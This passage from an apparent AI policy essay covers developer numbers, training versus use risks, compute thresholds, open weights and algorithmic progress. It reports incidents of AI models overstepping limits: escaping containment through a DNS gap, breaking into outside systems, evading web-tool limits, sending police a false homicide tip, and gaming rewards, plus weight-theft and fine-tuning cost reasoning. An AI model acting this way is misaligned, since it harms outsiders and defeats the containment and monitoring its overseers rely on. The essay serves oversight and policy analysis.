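One developer is safer than five under the formula, but the formula doesn't account for what a sole developer might do with its power. A company or government that alone controlled the most capable AI could use it against political opponents or other countries, and nobody else would have a comparable system to resist with. Outside checks would also weaken, because researchers could not compare the developer's safety claims with a rival's results, and employees who objected would have nowhere else to do the same work.

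The size of this loss depends on how much good people do by acting without permission. Bostrom and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues from such history that acting alone has usually done good. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the record is unclear, but suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that past societies may have been too deferential, so that a bias towards acting alone did some good. Neither side offers a systematic count of cases. Ellsberg's example supports protecting whistleblowers at AI companies more than it supports letting more companies train dangerous models, because leaking information doesn't require the computing power needed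 to train a model.

Amodei makes a different case for having several developers. He argues that a company that adopts a good safety practice attracts recruits who value it, and its rivals then copy the practice to compete for staff. He has an interest in this argument because it justifies his own company's place at the frontier. But the mechanism is plausible, and it requires more than one employer.

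Adding developers raises the risk of catastrophe but can reduce the risk that one of them seizes power. Suppose each developer adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of catastrophe, and a lone developer has a 1% yearly chance of seizing power, which falls in proportion to the number of developers. The total yearly risk is then 1.1% with one developer, about 0.6% with three, and 1.1% again with ten. These inputs are invented, and rivals might race each other instead of restraining each other, but under assumptions like these the safest number of developers is small but greater than one.

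Governments can also limit the number of builders and still have outsiders check their systems, because checking a system takes far fewer chips than training one. They could place independent evaluators inside each company, as Amodei proposes, and have them report to more than one authority. If only one project remained, several governments could share control of it, so that no leader could decide alone how to use it.

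## Deciding whether training or use is the dangerous step

An AI system can do harm while its developer is training and testing it, when people run many copies of it, or after its weights reach someone the developer does not control. The right time to intervene differs in each case. For example, requiring government approval before a model goes on sale would not stop it from escaping the laboratory during training.

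| Where the danger arises | Controls that act in time | Controls that come too late |
|---|---|---|
| Training and internal testing | Approval before a run starts, isolation from the internet, live monitoring, a working off switch | Approval at release, customer checks |
| Running the model at scale | Customer checks, monitoring of accounts, limits on the chips that run models | Caps on training |
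| Weights outside the developer's control | Security standards, bans on publication | Off switches, customer checks, caps on new training |

### Danger before release

In the later part of training, called reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as writing a program or searching for information, and the developer's software strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. So the model already acts during training, often with real tools, and nobody reads most of its attempts.

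On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model was doing a search task on computers that were supposed to be offline. It found a gap in the system that translates website names into addresses and used it to question an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

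Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused some training in August, after an unreleased model escaped. During a cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI models had reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A regulator that examined models only at release would not have examined that model.

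OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages, research, use by the company's own staff, and public release, with a safety review before the model moves from one to the next. Research models now train without internet access, and a central system can cut off their output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no off switch. A rule that applied only to public release would also miss the middle stage, when staff use the model outside its isolated environment, with access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code.

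Such events can also go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. The finished model had by then been on sale for months, so even an honest application for approval would have left the incident out.

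Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) added some milder cases. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around token or fee requirements for data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some cases involved US government agency websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

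In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to make up and perform example tasks on random web pages. The instructions forbade logging in and buying things, but not submitting forms. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring detects such behaviour. Haiku 4.5 went on sale in October 2025, so approval at release would have come nine months before the false tip.

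These incidents are evidence that models can harm outsiders before release or during a developer's own tests. They are weak evidence about whether models could cause a catastrophe, since the reported damage was limited. The list may also be incomplete, because most of it comes from two companies that searched their own records and published what they found.

A control on this kind of danger has to apply before or during training. Developers can sometimes undo a mistake, but only if someone notices it in time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing the model game its rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*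 was looser. It required safeguards during development only for models at its highest danger level, "Critical". For models at the level below, "High", the safeguards had to be ready by deployment.

Governments could start with a reporting duty, which Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, supports in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Companies would have to notify an organisation if their models circumvent its security and materially access its protected systems during development or evaluation. This level 1 control costs little and would show regulators which laboratories have weak containment, but only after a break-in.

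If the first escape could be permanent, regulators need level 3 powers to approve training runs and inspect the containment themselves, because a developer's own assurance is not enough. Three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, outside evaluators reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal system, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

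### Danger in use

Some harms require only running a finished model. Generating each token, which is a word or piece of a word, takes about two operations per active parameter, meaning each weight the model uses for that token. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 2×10^11 operations per token.

An H100 running at 20% of its rated 10^15 operations per second produces about 1,000 tokens a second. An agent (a copy of the model working through a task by itself) might use 50 tokens a second, so one chip supports about 20 agents and a thousand chips about 20,000.

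The estimate of 20,000 agents is rough, because a large model may need several chips per copy and agents that keep long documents in memory run more slowly. But even 2,000 agents working day and night could search a great many hospital networks for flaws.

A thousand chips is a small cluster compared with the tens of thousands used to train a leading model. Running them at this rate for a year would take about 6×10^24 operations, one-sixteenth of the 10^26 that triggered reporting under the 2023 US executive order. That threshold also counted only training, so running agents would not have triggered it. Sixteen chips, the most that anyone could keep unmonitored under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, would support 320 agents. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has already set 10,000 agents to work on one mathematical problem, which would take about 500 chips by this calculation.

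A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse suspicious requests, limit each customer's use and close accounts. OpenAI also looks for misuse spread over several accounts and reserves some cybersecurity and biology tools for vetted users. Regulators could require every company that serves a dangerous model to take such measures. They could also make cloud companies identify customers who rent large blocks of chips, although a criminal's AI agents may look much like a call centre's from outside.

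### What a training threshold misses

A rule covering only large training runs is easiest to justify when capability depends mainly on the size of the run. Four practices weaken that link.

**Inference scaling** means using more computing power each time a model works on a problem, such as by letting it reason longer or by running many attempts and keeping the best. This may let a model just below a training threshold do work that would otherwise require one above it. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences depend on whether developers use the extra computing power to serve users or for further training.

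If AI companies use the extra computing power to run models for users, Ord expects this to undermine governance by training thresholds, but also to make open weights and weight security somewhat less important. Someone who already has a model's weights would still need enough chips to run it well, so limits on chips would still restrain them. Suppose that a dangerous task takes 100 times as much reasoning as an ordinary one. A thousand chips would then do only as much of that work as 200 agents working at the ordinary rate, and a thief's 16 chips only as much as three.

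Ord finds the effects more ambiguous if the extra computing power goes into training. A developer can let a model reason at length, collect its best answers, and train the next version to give them directly. The new model needs little computing power to run, and anyone who steals it benefits from the earlier reasoning without having to repeat it. A training threshold should therefore count the operations that produce training data as well as those that adjust the weights.

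**Fine-tuning** is a short round of further training on a finished model. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, three times as many as running the model. Fine-tuning the model in the calculation above on 100 million tokens would take 6×10^19 operations, less than 1% of the 10^22 at which the treaty by Scher and colleagues begins to require approval. One H100-equivalent running at 40% of its rated speed could do this in about two days.

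Further training can change what a model is willing to do. For an experiment described in its August report, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 sets of practice tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems, and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. It had not misbehaved to the same degree before the extra training. Anthropic was studying accidents, but an attacker could deliberately use further training to remove a model's safeguards.

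**Distillation** means training one model on another's outputs. At the rate calculated above, 100 chips could generate 10 billion tokens in a little over a day. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on that text would take 6×10^20 operations, again well below 10^22. The copy is usually less capable than the original, especially on tasks the text doesn't cover, but an attacker may need only one skill. Developers can look for customers who collect outputs on this scale, as OpenAI does, but they can't get the text back once a customer has it.

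Stealing a model's weights requires no training. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Copying it would take a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but about three months at one megabit per second. Limiting outbound traffic can therefore give a security team time to notice a theft. Anthropic now blocks outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and has cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. It wants to guard against both thieves and its own models breaking out.

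A training cap is still useful, because fine-tuning, distillation and theft all start from a capable model that someone has already trained, and inference scaling works better with one. A cap that prevents the first dangerous model also prevents copies of it. Once such a model exists, the cap still slows the development of more capable ones, but it does not control who can use the existing one.

### Open weights

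Publishing a model's weights removes the developer's control over its use. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without filters or logs, fine-tune it to answer requests it was trained to refuse, and pass it on. A company that discovers a danger in a closed model can withdraw it the same day, but if the weights are public, people who want the dangerous version will keep it even after the company publishes a corrected one.

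Tests before publication may also underestimate the danger, because users will later add better tools, longer reasoning and further training. A regulator that approves an open release is therefore approving any improvements people might make to the model afterwards.

The best open-weight models are Chinese and currently some months behind the best closed models. They are further behind the stronger models that leading companies have not released. Lehane expects open models to "increasingly approach today's frontier and become broadly available". The lag limits how long controls on closed models can work. If the lag is six months, customer checks can keep a new capability from attackers for about six months after the first company reaches it, unless the open developers stop publishing or fall further behind.

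The argument for banning new releases is that a mistaken release is permanent, while a mistaken delay only withholds some benefits for a while. The unilateralist's curse strengthens this argument, since it takes only one optimistic developer to make a mistaken release. A ban is also relatively easy to enforce against companies that obey the law, because widespread publication is hard to hide.

Lehane argues that frontier safety rules should not become a policy on open weights. Open models can help defenders secure their software, and they suit customers who must keep data on their own machines or in their own country. Most open models compete on cost, control and speed and are not at the frontier. Lehane also warns that badly designed rules could weaken competition, protect the largest companies and push innovation abroad. Open weights also benefit safety because researchers can examine a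 model without its developer's permission.

A ban by the United States alone would not be worthwhile, because it would remove American open models while leaving the stronger Chinese ones available. The benefits of a ban depend on China joining or on Chinese developers deciding for their own reasons to stop publishing.

A broad ban would also cover many models that pose little danger. A narrower rule would forbid publishing a model only if, after testers had fine-tuned it for harm and given it good tools, it could do something that society could not withstand. This would leave most of the uses that Lehane defends untouched, but safety policy would still have to cover open weights. Lehane also wants mandatory national rules based on capability and thinks companies should have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour. The developer of an open model cannot monitor copies on other people's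 computers, so a law that required monitoring of all use above some level of capability would in effect ban open release above that level.

Where the evidence is unclear, a regulator could require a developer to delay publishing a model's weights. The developer would serve the model from its own servers for a year, say, while investigators studied attempted misuse and testers tried to remove its safeguards. If the results were good, it could then publish the weights. Open developers would lose some of their market, since a year-old model is worth less, but the decision to publish would be based on experience with real users as well as laboratory tests.

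### What a freeze would leave behind

To help identify the dangerous step, we can ask whether the danger would remain if everyone stopped training new models and altering old ones today, but could still run the models they already had.

If the threat would not exist without further training, future training is the dangerous step. The clearest example is a superintelligence that nobody has yet built. Training caps and inspections can prevent that danger, and limits on research can help them stay effective for longer.

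If an existing model is dangerous to use, the right controls depend on who holds its weights. If only a few developers have them, regulators should concentrate on security and customer checks, because new training caps cannot remove an ability that already exists. If anyone can download them, regulators can only restrict the chips that run the model or help society defend itself. A limit of 16 chips per owner might be enough to prevent an attack that needs 20,000 AI agents, but not one that needs 300.

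The thought experiment should then allow for fine-tuning and distillation. A model that is harmless as published may become dangerous after two days of further training on a single chip. Preventing that by controlling hardware would take something close to level 5, so stopping publication is far better.

Some dangers arise in both training and use. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's September pause covered training and evaluating its most capable models, as well as running them with tools. The research model had reached the internet during training, but it could have tried again without further training. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model and planned a new run instead.

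## Estimating the computing power that dangerous capability requires

A regulator that caps training has to set a maximum number of operations, which should be based on an estimate of how much computing a particular danger requires. That estimate is uncertain because outsiders often have to guess how much computing went into existing models, and nobody knows how much it takes to make a model dangerous. Guesses about existing models are often off by a factor of ten or less, but estimates of what a dangerous model requires could easily be off by a factor of a hundred.

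### Measuring a training run

Training a language model takes approximately 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Of the six operations per parameter per token, two calculate the model's prediction, as they would when running the model, and four calculate how to correct the weights.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so its training took about

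6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give an answer 18 times too high. The formula also covers only the main training run, so it leaves out failed runs, experiments, the use of other models to generate training text, and most reinforcement learning.

If a developer does not publish N and D, an outsider can multiply the number of chips by their rated speed, the share of that speed they reached and the length of the run. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's training compute this way. If the hardware is secret too, the last resort is to infer compute from test scores. Epoch AI tried this on models whose true figures it knew and was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, it estimated 4.6×10^24 when the true figure was 1.0×10^24. A regulator using this method to enforce a cap of 10^24 would have accused a developer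 who was at the cap of using more than four times the allowed compute.

Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's figures, gives 90% error ranges for estimates of computing power. The ranges are a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones.

### Thresholds and models on one scale

| Operations | Threshold | Model |
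|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Approval and monitoring under the treaty by Scher and colleagues | |
| 10^23 | Reporting of biology models under the revoked US order | |
| 10^24 | Ban under the same treaty | |
| 3.3×10^24 | | DeepSeek-V3 |
| About 5×10^24 | | gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | |
| 2.1×10^25 | | GPT-4 |
| 3.8×10^25 | | Llama 3.1-405B |
| 6.6×10^25 | | GPT-5 (rough estimate) |
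| 10^26 | California's SB 53; general reporting under the revoked US order | |
| About 5×10^26 | | Grok 4 |
| 10^27 | Highest ban among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare | |

The thresholds trigger different duties. Above 10^25, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and its developer must test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law limits the size of the models that developers may train.

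Some of these numbers are rough, as the GPT-5 figure shows. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list put the earlier GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10^25, slightly below the estimate for GPT-5. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-4.5 very likely used more compute. If so, at least one of the two figures is wrong.

In September 2026, Epoch AI's online data summary still listed the training run for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, as the largest known. Larger, undisclosed runs have probably happened since, because the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, that many chips would perform about 2×10^27 operations in 90 days, four times as many as were used to train Grok 4.

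### Testing models of known size

The most direct way to estimate how much training compute a dangerous capability requires is to test models whose training compute is known. If a model has the capability, its training compute is an upper limit on the amount required.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models attack computer networks. One test simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6, a leading closed model, up to step 11 and then stalled. On shorter tasks that each test a single hacking skill, it did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released four months before GLM-5.2.

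The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists GLM-5.2 with 40 billion active parameters. If Z.ai trained it on 15 to 30 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.6×10^24 to 7.2×10^24 operations, before any reinforcement learning. So the hacking skills that a leading closed model had in February 2026 probably require less pretraining than the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. A cap meant to stop those skills from spreading would have to be below that threshold.

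A failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one, so a test that GLM-5.2 failed does not prove that 5×10^24 operations are too few to produce the ability tested. AISI says it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and it could not tell whether they stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long task. Further training can also add the missing ability. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai improved the next version at coding through further training alone, keeping the same underlying model.

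Success in a simulation can overstate a model's ability, because AISI's simulated networks have no defenders watching for intruders. A result for one danger also does not carry over to another. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, rated GLM-5.2 as equal to a February 2026 model at hacking but to a December 2025 model overall.

We can still roughly estimate the computing power needed to train an AI that can complete the 32-step attack. GLM-5.2, trained with about 5×10^24 operations, could not complete it. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If one of them can complete the attack, and its training took no more than the 2×10^27 operations that the largest data centre could perform in 90 days, the requirement is between the two figures. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 10^26, give or take a factor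 of about 20. Since the lower limit is so weak, a factor of 100 is a more realistic margin of error.

### Extrapolating from smaller models

Researchers can estimate the computing power needed for a danger that no model yet poses by extending the trend from smaller models. Scaling laws describe how a model's average prediction error falls fairly smoothly as its training compute rises, but practical abilities improve much less regularly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a legal overview, reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2×10^22 operations.

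Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. A model that completes each step of a 32-step attack with 90% reliability will finish the whole attack about 3% of the time. If its reliability per step rises to 99%, it will finish about 72% of the time. Even if that rise is gradual, anyone who counts only completed attacks will see almost no danger and then a sudden jump. Evaluators should therefore track progress on the individual steps, even though the damage comes from completed attacks.

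Small errors in the trend also become large errors in the compute estimate. Suppose that a test score rises 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and that a model becomes dangerous 20 points above today's best score. Reaching that level would then take 100 times today's compute. It would take only 10 times if the true slope were 20 points and 10,000 times if it were 5, so a twofold error in either direction gives a thousandfold range of estimates.

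Trends also combine models trained with good and bad methods. Grok 4 was pre-trained on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Some suspect that xAI's algorithms were worse than its competitors'.

### Comparing models with the brain

If the danger is a system that can do whatever a person can, the human brain is a crude guide to the computing power required. A 2020 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the brain's computing speed at very roughly 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person would perform 10^22 to 10^26 operations while growing up and learning a profession. The middle of that range is 10^24, which is also the threshold for the ban that Scher and colleagues propose.

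The match offers little reassurance, because developers have trained many models with more than 10^24 operations that could not do everything a person can. A child starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and counting the computation in that process would raise the estimate by more than ten orders of magnitude. The comparison shows that human-level ability is physically possible with modest computing. But a regulator cannot use it to predict when today's training methods will reach that level, or to assess narrower dangers, since a model can be excellent at hacking without matching a person at anything else.

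### Choosing a low number out of caution

Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much computing power is dangerous, and they prefer a conservative threshold because one set too high could be disastrous. Their threshold of 10^24 is just below several models that were already close to the frontier in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24.

This is a judgement about which mistake is worse. It is reasonable if the harm is extinction, but it gives no reason to prefer 10^24 to 10^23 or 10^25. Existing models have not caused a catastrophe, which gives some support to a cap near their level. But Scher and colleagues expect models trained at 10^24 to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement takes effect, which would weaken that evidence.

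### Why regulators use compute anyway

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the standard case for basing laws on compute, even though it is very uncertain where danger begins. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before the run starts, when nobody can yet test the model. The calculation takes little work, and a cloud company could confirm the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Using more compute also costs more, so small companies and universities fall below the threshold.

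Heim and Koessler wanted to use compute only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold would trigger notification and testing, and the test results would determine what safeguards the developer needed. If the tests showed that a model was harmless, its developer would have little more to do.

Several of Heim and Koessler's premises have since weakened. In 2024 they advised regulators to count only the computing power used in pre-training, the long initial run on a large body of data, because later fine-tuning usually added only about 1%. Around September of that year, developers learned to train models to reason through problems at length. Epoch AI estimates that this let them cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to refine could be matched by one that cost $20 million to pre-train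 and the same $2 million to refine. Heim and Koessler had expected better methods to erode thresholds gradually, but this one change cut the computing power needed for some capabilities almost tenfold.

The laws partly address this problem. The EU counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data towards its threshold, and SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by combining a small pre-training run with a large reinforcement learning run. But these rules don't help if the total computing power needed for a dangerous capability has fallen.

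Using more computing when a model runs, known as inference scaling, can also substitute for training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that reasons longer or makes many attempts. Like the revoked US order, the EU law imposes no duties based on that extra computing.

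Narrow biology models escape general compute thresholds for a different reason. They learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and they can be useful for designing organisms with a fraction of the computing power used to train a chatbot. Epoch AI searched in mid-2025 and found no public biology model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The 2023 US order had addressed this by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times below its general one. A regulator worried about engineered viruses needs a similar separate threshold.

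Training compute also doesn't indicate how well a developer has protected a model against misuse. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in its comparison. Two models trained with the same compute can therefore pose quite different risks.

Outside verification is still mostly hypothetical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that existing thresholds rely on figures developers report themselves, and that no regulator has an independent technical way to check them.

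A threshold also stops singling out a few large actors once it falls well behind the frontier. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single site could already repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month, and expected another to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. Regulators can respond by changing the threshold, and the European Commission may do so without the full approval of Parliament, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, while evidence that the models above it are harmless, or an influx of small developers, is a reason to raise it.

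Compute is still the best available basis for deciding which training runs to ask questions about, because nothing else can be measured before training starts. It is much weaker as the sole basis for a ban, because any error in the estimate would either allow a dangerous model or forbid a harmless one.

### Setting a safety margin

A regulator can handle this uncertainty as engineers do, by building in a margin. The 32-step attack is estimated to require 10^26 operations. If there is a 90% chance that the true requirement is within a factor of 100 of this estimate, and the error is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, its standard deviation is 2 ÷ 1.645, or about 1.2 powers of ten. The regulator can then calculate the chance that the true requirement lies below a given cap, which would allow a developer to train a dangerous model legally.

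| Cap | Chance that the cap is too high | Models at or above the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 50% | Grok 4 and other very large models |
| 10^25 | 21% | GPT-4, Llama 3.1-405B and at least 31 others by mid-2025 |
| 10^24 | 5% | DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b as well |
| 10^23 | 0.7% | At least 324 models by May 2025 |

A cap at the central estimate has a 50% chance of failing. Reducing that risk to 5% requires a cap 100 times lower, at 10^24 FLOP, which would forbid anyone to train a new model on the scale of those that businesses and researchers use every day. A cap at 10^23 FLOP would cover hundreds of models by Epoch AI's count, most of them probably harmless.

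How low to set the cap depends on how severe the harm would be. Lowering it from 10^25 to 10^24 reduces the chance of failure by about 16 percentage points. If someone is sure to train the dangerous model once it is legal, this step is worthwhile if the disaster would be more than about six times as bad as losing all new models between those two levels. Lowering the cap again to 10^23 reduces the chance of failure by only 4 points, so the disaster would have to be at least 23 times as bad as losing the additional models. Someone trying to prevent extinction will easily accept both steps, while someone worried about attacks on company networks may accept neither.

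Better evidence would allow a smaller margin. If research narrowed the error from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10, a cap of 10^25 would give the same 5% risk that now requires 10^24. If evaluators could show convincingly that no model below 10^25 can complete the attack, a cap at that level would be safe for the moment, and the risk at 10^26 would fall from 50% to 37%. Measuring training runs more precisely would matter much less, because even if inspectors' figures were wrong by up to a factor of 3, the margin for a 5% risk would grow only from 100 to about 114.

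A regulator can also attach different duties to different levels of computing power. Notification burdens developers little, so it can begin far below the central estimate, while an outright ban begins higher up. Scher and colleagues propose two such thresholds, a hundredfold apart. Between the two, a regulator could follow Heim and Koessler's suggestion and apply precautions automatically, provided the developer can have them lifted once they prove unnecessary. Harmless models would then be delayed rather than permanently banned, which makes a wide margin easier to tolerate.

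The margin also has to last as long as the regime. If the compute needed for the attack falls threefold a year, a hundredfold margin will be gone in a little over four years. By then, a cap that began with a 5% chance of failure will have a 50% chance.

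## Projecting how fast that requirement falls

A hundredfold safety margin would last about four years if the compute needed for a dangerous capability fell threefold a year, but only two years if it fell tenfold. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports published estimates of this rate from 3x to 60x a year. Regulators who agree on how much compute a dangerous capability requires today can therefore disagree widely about how long a cap will work.

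### Turning a rate into a deadline

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. It comes from better training methods and better data, and researchers write it as a factor, such as 3x a year. Suppose that a capability requires R operations today, that an actor can perform A operations, and that the requirement falls by a factor of f each year. The capability then comes within the actor's reach after

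years = ln(R ÷ A) ÷ ln(f).

The table applies this to a capability that requires 10^26 operations today, the rough central estimate for the 32-step network attack. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100-equivalents perform about 2×10^23 operations in a year, and one performs about 1.25×10^22.

| Yearly fall | Years until 10^24 operations are enough | Years until a year on 16 H100-equivalents is enough | Years until a year on one H100-equivalent is enough |
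|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 11.4 | 15.3 | 22.2 |
| 3x | 4.2 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| 10x | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 20x | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 60x | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

An error in the rate can do more harm than a large error in the estimate of today's requirement. If the requirement falls 3x a year, 16 chips are enough after 5.7 years. That time shrinks to 3.6 years if the regulator has overestimated today's requirement tenfold, and to 2.7 years if the true rate is 10x a year instead.

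Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing speed per dollar improves about 1.3x a year. Combined with algorithmic progress of 3x a year, this cuts the cost of a given capability about 3.9-fold a year, so a $100 million training run would cost about $100,000 after five years. With algorithmic progress of 10x a year, the same drop would take less than three years. Cheaper chips increase the number of people who can afford to break a cap on training operations, though they don't change how many operations the cap should allow.

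### Where the estimates come from

The 3x figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the size, training data and date of language models from 2012 to 2023, and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. That is 2.83x a year, which most people round to 3.

Ho and colleagues left out gains from stages after pre-training, such as reinforcement learning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that those stages add another 3x a year. Multiplying that by the 3x a year from pre-training gives 9x a year.

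Newer studies mostly find faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale of capability. Its main analysis measures how much extra compute helps within a family of similar models, then attributes the remaining improvement to better methods. A simpler check looks for later models that match an earlier one with less compute. Scher used a similar approach in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), drawing a line through the models that set a new low for compute at each level of capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used a statistical model and got 3x again.

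| Estimate | Yearly fall | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, pre-training only | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3x | 2x to 40x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6x | 2x to 50x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison | 10x | 2x to 400x |
| Scher, median of capability levels | 16x | |
| Scher, weighted average of the same levels | 57x | |
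| Scher, overall judgement | 20x | 2x to 200x |

The ranges are wide because developers rarely publish their training compute and tests go out of date quickly. Many of the studies also assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho calls the evidence shoddy and admits that one of Ho's own papers may have overstated the growth rate by up to a factor of nine. Ho's best guess is still about 10x a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2x and 50x.

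Simple comparisons tend to give somewhat lower figures. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and does far better on a standard knowledge test. Ho estimates 2x to 5x a year from this comparison. Among the Chinese Qwen models, *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* finds roughly 1x to 10x, with higher figures over longer periods.

A regulator can use Ho's range to estimate how long a margin will last. If the error is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, a hundredfold margin has a 97% chance of lasting one year, a 50% chance of lasting two, and only a 14% chance of lasting five, because five years requires a rate below 2.5x a year.

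### Catching up is faster than leading

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher distinguishes catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to repeat something a model has already done, from frontier progress, the increase in the best achievable capabilities that comes from better methods. Catch-up progress is fairly easy to measure from release dates, test scores and compute estimates. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how well researchers in 2012, say, would have done with their own methods and a modern amount of compute.

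Catching up is probably faster, because followers know that the goal is achievable and can train on the leading model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early product of distillation, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. That figure excludes the original's training compute, which is reasonable for a regulator worried about people who can get the original's outputs for almost nothing.

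Scher's 16x to 57x is a catch-up rate for 2023 to 2025. As a check, Scher compared two Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with about a tenth of the training compute, which works out to a reduction of roughly 40x a year. But it also cost more to use because it produced much longer answers, so some of the computation had moved from training to inference.

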